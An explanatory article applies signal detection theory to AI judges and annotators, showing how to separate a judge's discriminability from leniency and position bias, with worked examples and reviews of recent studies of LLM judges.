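# Separating response bias from discriminability in AI judges and annotators

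## What are discriminability and response bias?

Discriminability and response bias describe how a person or system sorts cases into categories when the evidence is imperfect. Discriminability is how well the sorter can tell the categories apart. Response bias is a tendency to give one response more than another regardless of the evidence. For example, a doctor may find more tumours on scans than a colleague because she sees them better or because she calls more shadows tumours, and you can't tell which from the number of tumours she finds. Signal detection theory, developed across engineering, statistics and psychology, provides a way to measure discriminability and response bias separately.

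The same question arises when judging the work of AI systems. A judge gives verdicts on the quality of answers, and is called an AI judge if it is a language model or an annotator if it is a person. In a pairwise verdict, the judge sees two answers together and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In a single-answer grade, the judge sees one answer alone and gives it a score, or a pass or fail. Some benchmarks use both. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, uses pass-or-fail checks to assess whether a model followed its instructions and reached the right conclusions, then pairwise comparisons with another model's work to assess analytical quality and presentation.

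These verdicts are used to rank models, train them and monitor their output. Arena, a public leaderboard, turns people's votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, according to its *FAQ*. GDPval-AA, a benchmark in which models produce documents and spreadsheets, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to record a win, loss or tie for each pair, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. For training, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fine-tune a model on people's preferences, from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model's preferences replace them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that use one model to audit another's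 output in code review, content moderation and compliance work, because people can't check the output as fast as it is produced.

### The signal detection model

The theory was first used in radar, where an operator had to decide whether a trace on a noisy screen was an aircraft. An operator who was more willing to report an aircraft caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Engineers had worked out the mathematics by 1954, and at about the same time psychologists, including Wilson Tanner and John Swets, applied it to human perception. The central idea already existed in psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli. Gustav Fechner had proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, so the lighter of two weights occasionally feels heavier.

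Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* assumes that all the evidence about a case can be reduced to a single number. For a judge that grades answers one at a time as pass or fail, that number is the strength of its evidence that the answer is good. Good answers produce higher numbers on average, but the number is noisy, so some good answers look poor and some bad ones look convincing. Plotting how often each number occurs gives two bell curves of equal width, one for bad answers and one, further to the right, for good answers. The curves overlap, and no rule can sort every case in the overlap correctly.

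To reach a verdict, the judge applies a criterion, a point on the evidence scale above which it passes an answer and below which it fails it. The hit rate, H, is the share of good answers that it passes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad answers that it passes. Failing a good answer is a miss, which happens at a rate of 1 − H, and failing a bad answer is a correct rejection, which happens at a rate of 1 − F.

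The z-transform lets us work back from these rates to the hidden curves. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 0.99 and z(0.98) ≈ 2.05.

Now measure evidence in units of its noise and put zero midway between the two curves. Let d′ ("d-prime") stand for the distance between their means, so that the good answers centre on d′/2 and the bad ones on −d′/2, and let c stand for the position of the criterion. The share of good answers above c gives z(H) = d′/2 − c. The share of bad answers above c gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding them, yields

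d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity is discriminability, and the second, c, is the usual measure of response bias. A c of zero puts the criterion at the midpoint. A negative c means a lenient judge, which passes answers on weak evidence, and a positive c means a severe one. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), on when language models choose to act, uses the same convention and describes a positive c as conservative. Landy instead measures the criterion from the mean of the lower curve, which gives the same threshold a different number. The sign of c also depends on which response the analyst counts as "yes".

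The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This is common with AI judges that pass nearly everything. A standard fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) before computing the rates. Landy credits it to Michael Hautus, who suggested in 1995 that it is less biased than adjusting only the extreme rate. The model also assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which may not be true for a real judge.

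If the judge slides its criterion from severe to lenient while its evidence stays the same, H and F rise together. A plot of H against F for every possible criterion is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and its equation is

H = Φ[z(F) + d′]

where Φ reverses the z-transform and turns a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. Each value of d′ has its own curve. At d′ = 0 the curve is the diagonal, where the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and as d′ grows it bows towards the top left corner, where the judge passes every good answer and no bad one. Discriminability fixes the curve and the criterion fixes the point on it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, draw such curves for AI models that must refuse unsafe requests and comply with safe ones. Researchers need not coax a judge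 into several moods to trace a curve. A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 supplies four points at once, since the analyst can draw the pass mark between any two neighbouring scores.

### Judges A and B

Suppose judge A passes 84% of good answers and 16% of bad ones, while judge B passes 98% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. For A, d′ = 0.994 + 0.994, or about 1.99, and c = 0. For B, z(F) is zero, so d′ is about 2.05 and c is about −1.03. The table lists these values alongside some more common measures, including Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between two judges, adjusted for the matches expected by chance.

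| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 16% | 50% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| c | 0 | −1.03 |
| Accuracy, half the answers good | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy, nine in ten answers good | 84% | 93% |
| κ, half the answers good | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| κ, nine in ten answers good | 0.43 | 0.56 |

A and B discriminate about equally well, even though A's accuracy is ten points higher on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers. Moving B's criterion to the midpoint would make it pass about 85% of good answers and 15% of bad ones, for an accuracy of 85%. Because B's lower accuracy comes from where its criterion is set, training it to understand the answers better would address the wrong problem.

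Whether response bias is a fault depends on the job, and B's threshold is ideal for some jobs. Landy derives the best criterion from how common each kind of case is and what each kind of error costs. Measured from the midpoint, the best c is 1/d′ times the natural logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the share of bad answers times the cost of passing one, and the denominator is the share of good answers times the cost of failing one. By this formula, B's criterion is ideal when good answers outnumber bad ones by about eight to one and both errors cost the same. It is also ideal when good and bad answers are equally common but failing a good answer costs eight times as much as passing a bad one.

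### Why the common measures mix the two

Accuracy on a balanced set equals ½(1 + H − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Judges with the same accuracy therefore lie on a straight line in the ROC plot, while judges with the same d′ lie on a curve. When a judge's response bias changes, it moves along its curve, so its accuracy can change even though its d′ stays the same.

Chen and colleagues observed something close to this. They had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, varying how detailed an account of checking steps came with each recommendation and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. The figures here are for unlabelled reviews. The "yes" response was rejection, so a hit was the rejection of a flawed recommendation and a negative c meant readiness to reject. Without any account of steps, the overseers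 rejected 99% of flawed recommendations and 39% of sound ones. With a detailed account, they rejected practically all of the flawed ones and 60% of the sound ones. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66 and c from −0.94 to −1.59. The criterion clearly shifted. The steadiness of d′ is less certain, because with hit rates so near 100% its value depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. Still, there is no sign in the data that the overseers became worse at spotting errors, although the drop in accuracy alone would suggest it.

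Accuracy can also stay almost the same when a judge starts accepting many more wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct, with and without a plausible explanation attached. With explanations, the judges rejected 28.6% to 29.9% of wrong answers, depending on the kind of explanation, down from 42.4%. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, by about 11 points. The two changes nearly offset each other, so accuracy fell by less than two points from 58.3%. The average criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in average d′.

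Raw agreement is another name for accuracy, the share of verdicts that match trusted labels (verdicts taken as correct, usually from experts). Another weakness is that it depends on the mix of cases. When nine in ten answers are good, B agrees with the labels 93% of the time and A only 84%, even though A agrees more often than B on the balanced set. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree 90% of the time.

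Real judges fall in this range. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models grade feedback on school students' faulty Python programs. Most passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the human labels about 91% of the time and have a d′ of 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any model, and passed 83.8% of the valid, the least of any model. Those rates imply agreement of only about 82%, but a d′ of 1.07. On the equal-variance model, then, Gemini was stricter than the hypothetical judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

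Correcting for chance helps only partly. Cohen's κ is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is calculated from how often each judge gives each verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairwise comparisons, their raw agreement with people exceeded κ by 33 to 41 percentage points. The best judge by κ had 85% agreement and a κ of 0.51. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues leave out of the raw figure. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would mean a κ of 0.70. But κ removes only the advantage of guessing the common verdict. It still ranks A well ahead of B on the balanced set and B ahead of A on the lopsided one, although neither judge has changed.

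Consistency, the rate at which a judge repeats its own verdict on the same case, is an even worse guide to discriminability, because a strong enough bias guarantees it. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent but has no discriminability. Norman and colleagues found a milder position bias in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored at least 0.95 on test–retest reliability, yet over pairs shown in both orders Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Leniency can also raise consistency in single-answer grading. If the noise were independent at each reading, and nine answers in ten were good, A would repeat its own verdict 73% of the time and B 91%.

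### Position bias and criterion bias

Leniency and a preference for the first answer are both response biases, but they occur in different tasks. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, distinguish them by whether the judge sees one item or two at a time. A judge that classifies single items can show criterion bias, a tendency to say "pass" more or less readily than it would with its criterion at the midpoint. A judge that chooses between two items shown together can show position bias, a tendency to favor the item in a particular position.

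A pairwise choice has no pass mark. In the simplest model the judge forms evidence about both answers and picks the one with more, so any general generosity towards answers lifts both equally and drops out. Landy proves a neat result about this: the share of correct choices by an unbiased chooser equals the area under the ROC curve for judging single items. For A and B those areas are about 0.92 and 0.93. Asked to choose between a good answer and a bad one, the two judges would do almost equally well, and the ten-point gap in their balanced accuracy would vanish. (The d′ computed from pairs is larger than the single-item d′ by a factor of √2, because each pair offers two pieces of evidence, so figures from the two tasks are not directly comparable.)

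For this reason psychologists have often described forced choice as free of bias. Landy points out that it is free only of the bias towards "yes", and that people in such experiments often favour the first or the second interval. Düvel and Kopiez explain how an analyst can overlook this preference. A judge that calls one answer better also calls the other worse, so it uses both labels equally often, and c computed over all the answers is zero however strongly the judge favours one position. The bias appears only when the analyst counts verdicts by position, treating "the better answer came first" as the signal and "picked the first" as the "yes" response.

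## How do two presentation orders separate position bias from discriminability?

If the better answer always comes first, a judge that often picks it could have good discriminability or a bias toward the first position. Measuring how often the judge also picks the better answer when it comes second gives two rates, which are enough to solve for both discriminability and position bias. The two orders could use different pairs, but showing each pair in both orders ensures that the two sets are equally hard.

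### The difference model

Suppose the judge forms evidence x₁ about the answer shown first and x₂ about the answer shown second. Both are noisy. Measured in units of that noise, the better answer's evidence is higher by d′ on average. An unbiased judge picks the first answer whenever x₁ − x₂ is positive. Position bias adds a constant, b, so that the judge picks the first answer when

x₁ − x₂ + b > 0

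A positive b favours the first position. With b = 1, the judge picks the second answer only if the evidence for it is more than one unit stronger than the evidence for the first.

The variances of two independent noisy numbers add when we subtract one number from the other, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. Its mean is d′ when the better answer comes first and −d′ when the worse one does. Let H now be the rate at which the judge picks "first" when the better answer is first, and F the rate at which it picks "first" when the worse answer is first. Then

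z(H) = (d′ + b)/√2

z(F) = (−d′ + b)/√2

Because b has the same sign in both equations and d′ does not, subtracting them removes the bias and adding them removes the discriminability:

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formula for c is the same as for single answers, but a negative value now means a preference for the first position. Because c measures the bias in standard deviations of the difference, b = −√2 × c. In *question about c SOLVED!*, Divenyi (2013) quotes Samuel Mathias, who reached the same conversion with the help of simulations.

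Measuring d′ this way requires trusted labels because the analyst must know which answer is better, but position bias can be detected without them. Over pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge picks each position half the time, regardless of its d′. *BayesJudge* (2026) uses this kind of evidence to identify and correct position bias without labels.

### A worked example

If a judge picks the first answer 95% of the time when that answer is better and 45% of the time when it is worse, then z(H) is 1.645 and z(F) is −0.126, so d′ is about 1.25, c is about −0.76 and b is about 1.07.

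The judge is right in 95% of pairs with the better answer first and in 55% of pairs with the better answer second, for an average of 75%. With the same d′ and no bias, it would be right in Φ(1.25/√2), or about 81%, of pairs in either order. The bias therefore adds 14 points in one order and takes away 26 in the other. The gain is smaller because an unbiased judge would already get most pairs right, leaving few errors for the bias to correct. A test that always put the better answer first would show only the gain. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* gives the same warning about perception experiments, where the share of correct responses in the favoured interval overstates what the observer can detect.

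Now suppose the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and the noise in the two calls is independent. Multiplying the rates gives four outcomes:

- It picks the better answer both times in 0.95 × 0.55, or 52%, of pairs.
- It picks the worse answer both times in 0.05 × 0.45, or 2%.
- It picks the first position both times in 0.95 × 0.45, or 43%.
- It picks the second position both times in 0.05 × 0.55, or 3%.

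The judge flips on 46% of pairs, favoring one position on 43% and the other on 3%. This uneven split reveals position bias. An unbiased judge with the same d′ would still flip on 31% of pairs, but its flips would split evenly between the two positions.

Under these assumptions, an analyst could recover H and F without labels. The judge picks the first position in 70% of all calls, so H + F = 1.40. It picks the first position twice in 42.75% of pairs, so H × F = 0.4275. The two values are therefore 0.95 and 0.45, and H is the larger if the judge does better than chance. The method depends heavily on the calls being independent and the pairs being equally hard.

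### The logistic version

Most software for analysing judges replaces the bell curve with the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and simpler algebra. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use a model of this kind. Leaving out its terms for length and model family, it is

log-odds of picking the first answer = γ × (quality of first − quality of second) + β

The slope γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and the intercept β is its position bias. When the two answers are equally good, only β affects the judge's choice.

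For a judge like the one in the example, the choice between the logistic model and the bell curve makes little difference. Under the logistic model, the judge's log-odds of picking the first answer are 2.94 when the better answer is first and −0.20 when it is second. Half their difference, 1.57, is the effect of quality, and half their sum, 1.37, is the effect of position. Without the position effect, the judge's accuracy would be 83% under the logistic model and 81% under the bell curve. Between two equally good answers, it would pick the first about 80% of the time under the logistic model and 78% under the bell curve.

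If each answer keeps the same quality score in all its comparisons, an analyst can sometimes estimate the intercept β without showing any pair twice. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which this works. For example, if the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named answer shown first each time, adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores and leaves 3β. The approach fails if every comparison is against the same reference answer and that answer always comes second, because a preference for the first position is then indistinguishable from a weak reference. Showing some of the pairs in reverse order as well, or comparing some of the other answers directly with each other, would separate the two.

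Swapping the order isolates only a bias that stays with the position. A preference for long answers moves with the long answer, so the equations count it as part of the judge's assessment of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 419 pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, each judged in both orders. It reports that on one adversarial subset, where using both orders had not fixed the problem, correcting for length and format raised agreement with the trusted labels from 0.58 to 0.86. The equivalent of a swap for length bias is to write the same content at two lengths.

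### What averaging keeps and loses

A common remedy for position bias is to present each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This keeps the bias from favoring either answer, so two equally good answers each come out at 50%. But it doesn't restore the accuracy lost to the bias. The judge in the example still averages 75%, rather than the 81% it would score without bias. An analyst who assumed no bias and converted 75% to a d′ would get 0.95 instead of 1.25.

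Liu and colleagues derive the size of this error for the logistic model. Let D be the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. When the answers are close in quality, averaging over both orders shrinks the apparent sensitivity by a factor of about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

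They tested the prediction on real judges. They estimated position effects and quality scores from 594 prompts, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 other prompts, with and without the position term. Including the term raised the sensitivity estimate for 14 of the 15 judges with usable results. The shrinkage from omitting it was close to the prediction, with an average ratio of observed to predicted values of 1.03. This supports the logistic model as a description of these judges, although their true sensitivities are unknown.

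The loss is avoidable when a judge reports probabilities as well as a choice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) averages the probability that a model gives to the same answer in each order and describes this as removing position bias "by construction". Under the logistic model, averaging does remove the bias from the choice of winner, because the averaged probability exceeds one half exactly when the judge's evidence favours that answer. The average is still closer to one half than an unbiased judge's probability would be, so it understates how strongly the evidence favours the winner. If a judge reports only its choices and picks the first position in both orders, those choices don't show which answer had more evidence.

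The correction also fails when bias is very strong. In one dataset that Liu and colleagues analyse, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs. Without a position term, it ranked 17th of 18 judges by sensitivity. With one, its estimated sensitivity on the separate prompts was zero. That estimate is weak evidence that the model can't tell good answers from bad, because verdicts that almost never vary carry very little information about quality. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 199 of 200 pairs when it is better and in 197 of 200 when it is worse. Its d′ is 0.29, but picking the first answer in just one more of the pairs where it is worse would cut d′ to 0.18.

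### Graded verdicts

Some judges rate how much better one answer is, which allows a simpler calculation. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to compare candidate answers with a fixed reference answer, called the anchor, on a five-step scale. They scored the verdicts from +2 (first answer much better) to −2 (second answer much better), with 0 for a tie. For each judge, they ran 500 comparisons in both orders, with the candidate first in the forward order and second in the reverse.

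A real preference for the candidate changes sign when the candidate moves to second place, while a preference for a position does not. If q is the preference for the candidate and b is the preference for the first position, now in steps of the verdict scale, then forward = q + b and reverse = −q + b. Solving for each gives

q = (forward − reverse)/2

b = (forward + reverse)/2

| Judge | Mean q | Mean b | Correlation of q with reference scores | Ties when an answer meets itself |
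|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 | 42.3% |

DeepSeek and Qwen favor the second position by a third of a step, and Nemotron favors the first by nearly a whole step. A negative q is expected because the anchors were somewhat better than the average candidate. But if the candidate had always come first, DeepSeek's average verdict would have been −0.85, which overstates its preference for the anchor by more than half.

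The mean of q does not measure discriminability, because a judge that correctly preferred half the candidates to the anchor and the anchor to the other half could have a mean q of zero. Gondara and colleagues therefore correlated each candidate's q with the difference between the scores GPT-4 had previously given the candidate and the anchor. The correlation was moderate for DeepSeek and Qwen and close to zero for Nemotron, so Nemotron's problem goes beyond its bias. However, GPT-4's scores are another model's judgments, not trusted labels.

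Comparing an answer with itself checks for position bias without relying on the equations, since any verdict except a tie must come from position. Nemotron failed this check, with an average verdict of +0.92, close to its b. DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always declared a tie, which seems to conflict with their b of −0.33. They may have recognised that the texts were identical, or a bias of a third of a step may have been too small to move a verdict off zero. Either way, a judge that passes this check may still have position bias on pairs of different answers.

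The calculation assumes that the steps are equally large and that the scale has room for the bias. When one response is much better than the other, the verdict may already be near the end of the scale, and the calculation can then underestimate the bias. Suppose a judge's true q is 2 and its true b is 1. The forward verdict should be 3, but the scale stops at 2. The reverse verdict is −1. The equations then give q = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which are both too low.

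The same three judges also ran a tournament in which they saw each pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. With four candidates, an answer in any position on the list should win about 25% of the time. DeepSeek selected the last-listed answer in 44.6% of cases, and Nemotron selected the first-listed answer in 67.5%. A modest bias in single verdicts became a large one in the selection because the last-listed answer appeared second in all its comparisons.

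### Does the model describe people?

The difference model came from experiments in which people saw or heard two brief stimuli and said which one contained a signal. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested four common claims about these experiments. Two were that the task is free of bias and that its structure doesn't change sensitivity. The other two concerned the factor of √2 by which forced choice is supposed to improve on judging stimuli one at a time.

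Yeshurun and colleagues reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and then ran their own, in which people did a forced-choice task and a second task with the same timing. In the second task, people gave a yes-or-no verdict on each interval in turn, which was meant to expose the decision process that forced choice hides. Yeshurun and colleagues found little support for the claims that forced choice is unbiased and leaves sensitivity unchanged, and they rejected both claims about √2 based on their own experiment.

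The finding on bias is a reason to estimate c rather than assume it is zero. The failure of the √2 factor matters less for comparing judges on the same pairwise task, because dividing every d′ by the same constant doesn't change their ranking. It matters more for predicting pairwise accuracy from single-answer grades. For instance, judges A and B would choose correctly in 92% to 93% of pairs only if the √2 relation held for them.

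The finding on sensitivity is harder to fit into the equations, which assume that order shifts the criterion and leaves the evidence unchanged. Order may also affect how well a judge takes in each answer. Divenyi, for example, suspected that listeners give the second sound more weight because their memory of it is fresher. Two rates can't test the assumption, because a model with two unknowns fits them perfectly whether or not it is true. A better test uses pairs with a range of quality gaps and plots how often the judge picks one answer against the size of the gap. A constant bias shifts the whole curve sideways, while a change in sensitivity alters its slope. People comparing a fixed standard with a varying stimulus often show this change in slope, discriminating better when the standard comes first.

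Another rival explanation is that people guess when they are undecided, and favour one position when they guess. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) proposes such a model for the order effects it finds across published data. None of these experiments involved language models, which can access both answers when they decide and so don't have to rely on a fading memory of the first. The results for people therefore show only which assumptions could fail in an AI judge.

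### When the judge is nearly deterministic

The four outcomes in the worked example depend on the assumption that every call has fresh noise, but AI judges often have very little of it. Under greedy decoding, which Gondara and colleagues used, a model always produces its most probable next word or word fragment, so a repeated question should get the same verdict. Such a judge still makes mistakes, because it consistently rates some good answers as poor. Landy distinguishes external noise, such as fog that varies in density from one night to the next, from internal noise, such as variation in how neurons respond to identical stimuli. For a deterministic judge, the noise comes from differences between items, because answers of the same true quality vary in how convincing they appear.

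Suppose all the noise in the worked example is of this kind, and swapping the answers leaves the evidence about each one unchanged. Each pair then has a fixed difference in evidence. If that difference favours one answer by more than b, the judge picks that answer in both orders, even if it is the worse one. Otherwise, the judge picks whichever answer comes first each time. The table compares this case with fresh noise, for the biased judge and for an unbiased one with the same d′.

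| Outcome over both orders | Biased, fresh noise | Biased, noise between items | Unbiased, fresh noise | Unbiased, noise between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer twice | 52% | 55% | 66% | 81% |
| Worse answer twice | 2% | 5% | 4% | 19% |
| First position twice | 43% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Second position twice | 3% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% | 81% | 81% |

H, F, d′ and c are the same in both biased columns, so the two-order formulas still work, but d′ now depends on the set of pairs as well as on the judge. A set with more misleadingly polished answers would lower it. Because repeated calls now produce the same errors, only adding more pairs can make the estimates more precise.

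But the label-free method from the worked example fails here. The judge still picks the first position in 70% of calls, but it now picks it in both orders for 40% of pairs instead of 42.75%. Solving for H and F gives 1.00 and 0.40, where the true values are 0.95 and 0.45. The resulting d′ is infinite, so a small error about where the noise lies makes a mediocre judge appear to discriminate perfectly.

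In this pure case, every flip goes to the favoured position, and an unbiased judge never flips. Flips towards the other position must therefore come from something that changes between the two calls. The model's output may vary randomly, or the order may alter how the model reads a particular pair. In the second case, the judge could flip in both directions even if it always gave the same verdict when shown the same pair in the same order.

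## How much of the flipping in AI judges is systematic?

When a judge picks the first answer in both orders, the cause may be position bias or random variation between the two calls. The unbiased judge in the worked example flipped on 31% of pairs through noise alone. A flip rate is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the two causes can be separated.

### Two checks

One check is to ask the judge the same question again in the same order. The share of verdicts that change is a baseline for noise, and any increase over that baseline when the order is swapped comes from the order. The other check, used in the worked example, is whether the flips split evenly between the two positions.

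The two checks measure related but different things. For a given pair, let e be how much more often the judge picks an answer when it comes first than when it comes second. If the calls are independent and there are no ties, then

flips to the first position − flips to the second = e

flips after a swap − changes on repetition = e²

The biased judge in the worked example picks the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, so e = 0.40, which is also the difference between its rates of flipping toward the first and second positions. If each comparison were repeated in the same order, the judge would change about 10% of its verdicts when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 30% on average. Its flip rate when the order is swapped is 46%, only 16 points higher, and this excess equals 0.40 squared. A noisy judge can therefore have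 a fairly large bias even if its flip rate is only slightly above its repeat rate.

Over many pairs, the uneven split gives the average of e and the excess gives the average of e². If the order pushes a judge towards the first answer on some pairs and towards the second on others, those effects cancel in the split but not in the excess. An even split therefore doesn't prove that the flips are random.

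If there are two possible verdicts and the calls are independent, an unbiased judge flips on at most half the pairs, and it reaches half only by guessing. Any flip rate above 50% must therefore be partly systematic.

### How often verdicts change on repetition

Setting a model's temperature to 0 is supposed to make its output repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by running four judges ten times each on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The changes were concentrated in a few close pairs. On the pairs where Gemini's verdict ever changed, about 40% of its verdicts flipped.

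In a pilot, Ayyagari also reran the comparisons with the answers swapped, and the rerun rates in the two orders were almost identical (2.86% and 2.89% for one judge). The noise was therefore about as large in either order, but the judge's verdicts could still have differed between the orders. The two models compared also differed so much in quality that a moderate position bias would rarely have changed the winner.

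Noise is larger at higher temperatures and when the two answers are closer in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for their question, and on one question 56% did. But Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between trials, so the 13.6% mixes noise with order effects and can't serve as a baseline for a swap test.

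In the same study, the first-shown answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. These counts are hard to reconcile with the low rate of disagreement. If the tally counts votes by position, a judge that always preferred the same answer would split its votes about evenly between the positions, yet GPT-4o-mini was unanimous on eight questions. If the tally counts votes by answer, the 21 wins may just mean those answers were better.

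### Flips in both directions

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran both checks on 15 judges and collected more than 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with a fixed baseline model's answers, in both orders and without the option of a tie. For a sample of the pairs, each judge also answered the same prompt three times at a temperature of 1.

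They report how often a judge gave its most common verdict, how often it picked the same winner in both orders, and a score for the direction of its preference. These can be converted into the quantities above. With three trials and two options, the chance that two calls disagree is twice the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. The direction score equals the share of pairs flipped to the second position minus the share flipped to the first. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

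| Judge | Changed on repetition | Flipped after a swap | Flipped to first | Flipped to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 1% or less | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 33% | 13% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 30% | 4% | 26% |

For all four judges, swapping the answers changed far more verdicts than repeating the question. Most of the flipping was therefore systematic, but it went mainly one way only in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 split its flips almost evenly, so counting them by position alone would have suggested noise. Gemini 1.5 Flash shows most clearly that the order affected different pairs in different directions. It never changed a verdict on repetition, yet 13% of pairs flipped to the position it favoured less. The difference model doesn't allow this because its constant b is the same for every pair.

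Part of the explanation may be that the bias depends on the task. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second position on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Claude 3 Haiku had a moderate preference for the second position on MT-Bench and an extreme one on DevBench, where it was consistent on only 23% of pairs and nearly all the rest went to the second position. (DevBench allowed ties, and these figures include pairs with a tie in one order.)

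### Have newer judges lost the bias?

The models in that study are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the comparison in October 2026 with five current language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model judged 439 pairs of answers twice in the same order and once with the order swapped. For the current models, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 6 percentage points higher with the swap than with repetition. For the two older models, it was 37 and 21 points higher. The current models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on repetition, so none can have flipped on more than about 15% of pairs when the order was swapped.

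The study concludes that position bias has almost disappeared from language models used as judges. That conclusion is fair for the answer pairs it tested, which came from datasets of preferred and rejected answers. Other tests from 2026 found more position bias, though mostly in models from earlier in the year.

Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was furthest from an even split between the two positions, at 19.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was closest at 0.2. Without ties, the difference between the numbers of flips to each position, as a share of all pairs, is twice this distance. Qwen's flips to its favoured side therefore outnumbered its flips to the other side by about 38% of all pairs.

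Both of those last two models flip much more often when the answers are nearly alike. For the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, announced in April 2026, Lech Mazur (@LechMazur 2026) had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median judge flipped in 45% of decisive pairs and GPT-5.4, the worst, in 66%. GPT-5.4's rate is 16 points above the 50% ceiling for noise alone, but order accounts for more than those 16 points. If calls are independent, a judge that flips on 66% of pairs can change at most 34% of its verdicts when asked again with the answers in the same order, so at least 32 points of its flipping come from the order.

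The median judge's 45% flip rate alone doesn't rule out noise, but the version shown first won about 63% of the time in the benchmark. A judge with both rates would choose the first position in both orders on about 35% of pairs and the second position in both orders on about 10%.

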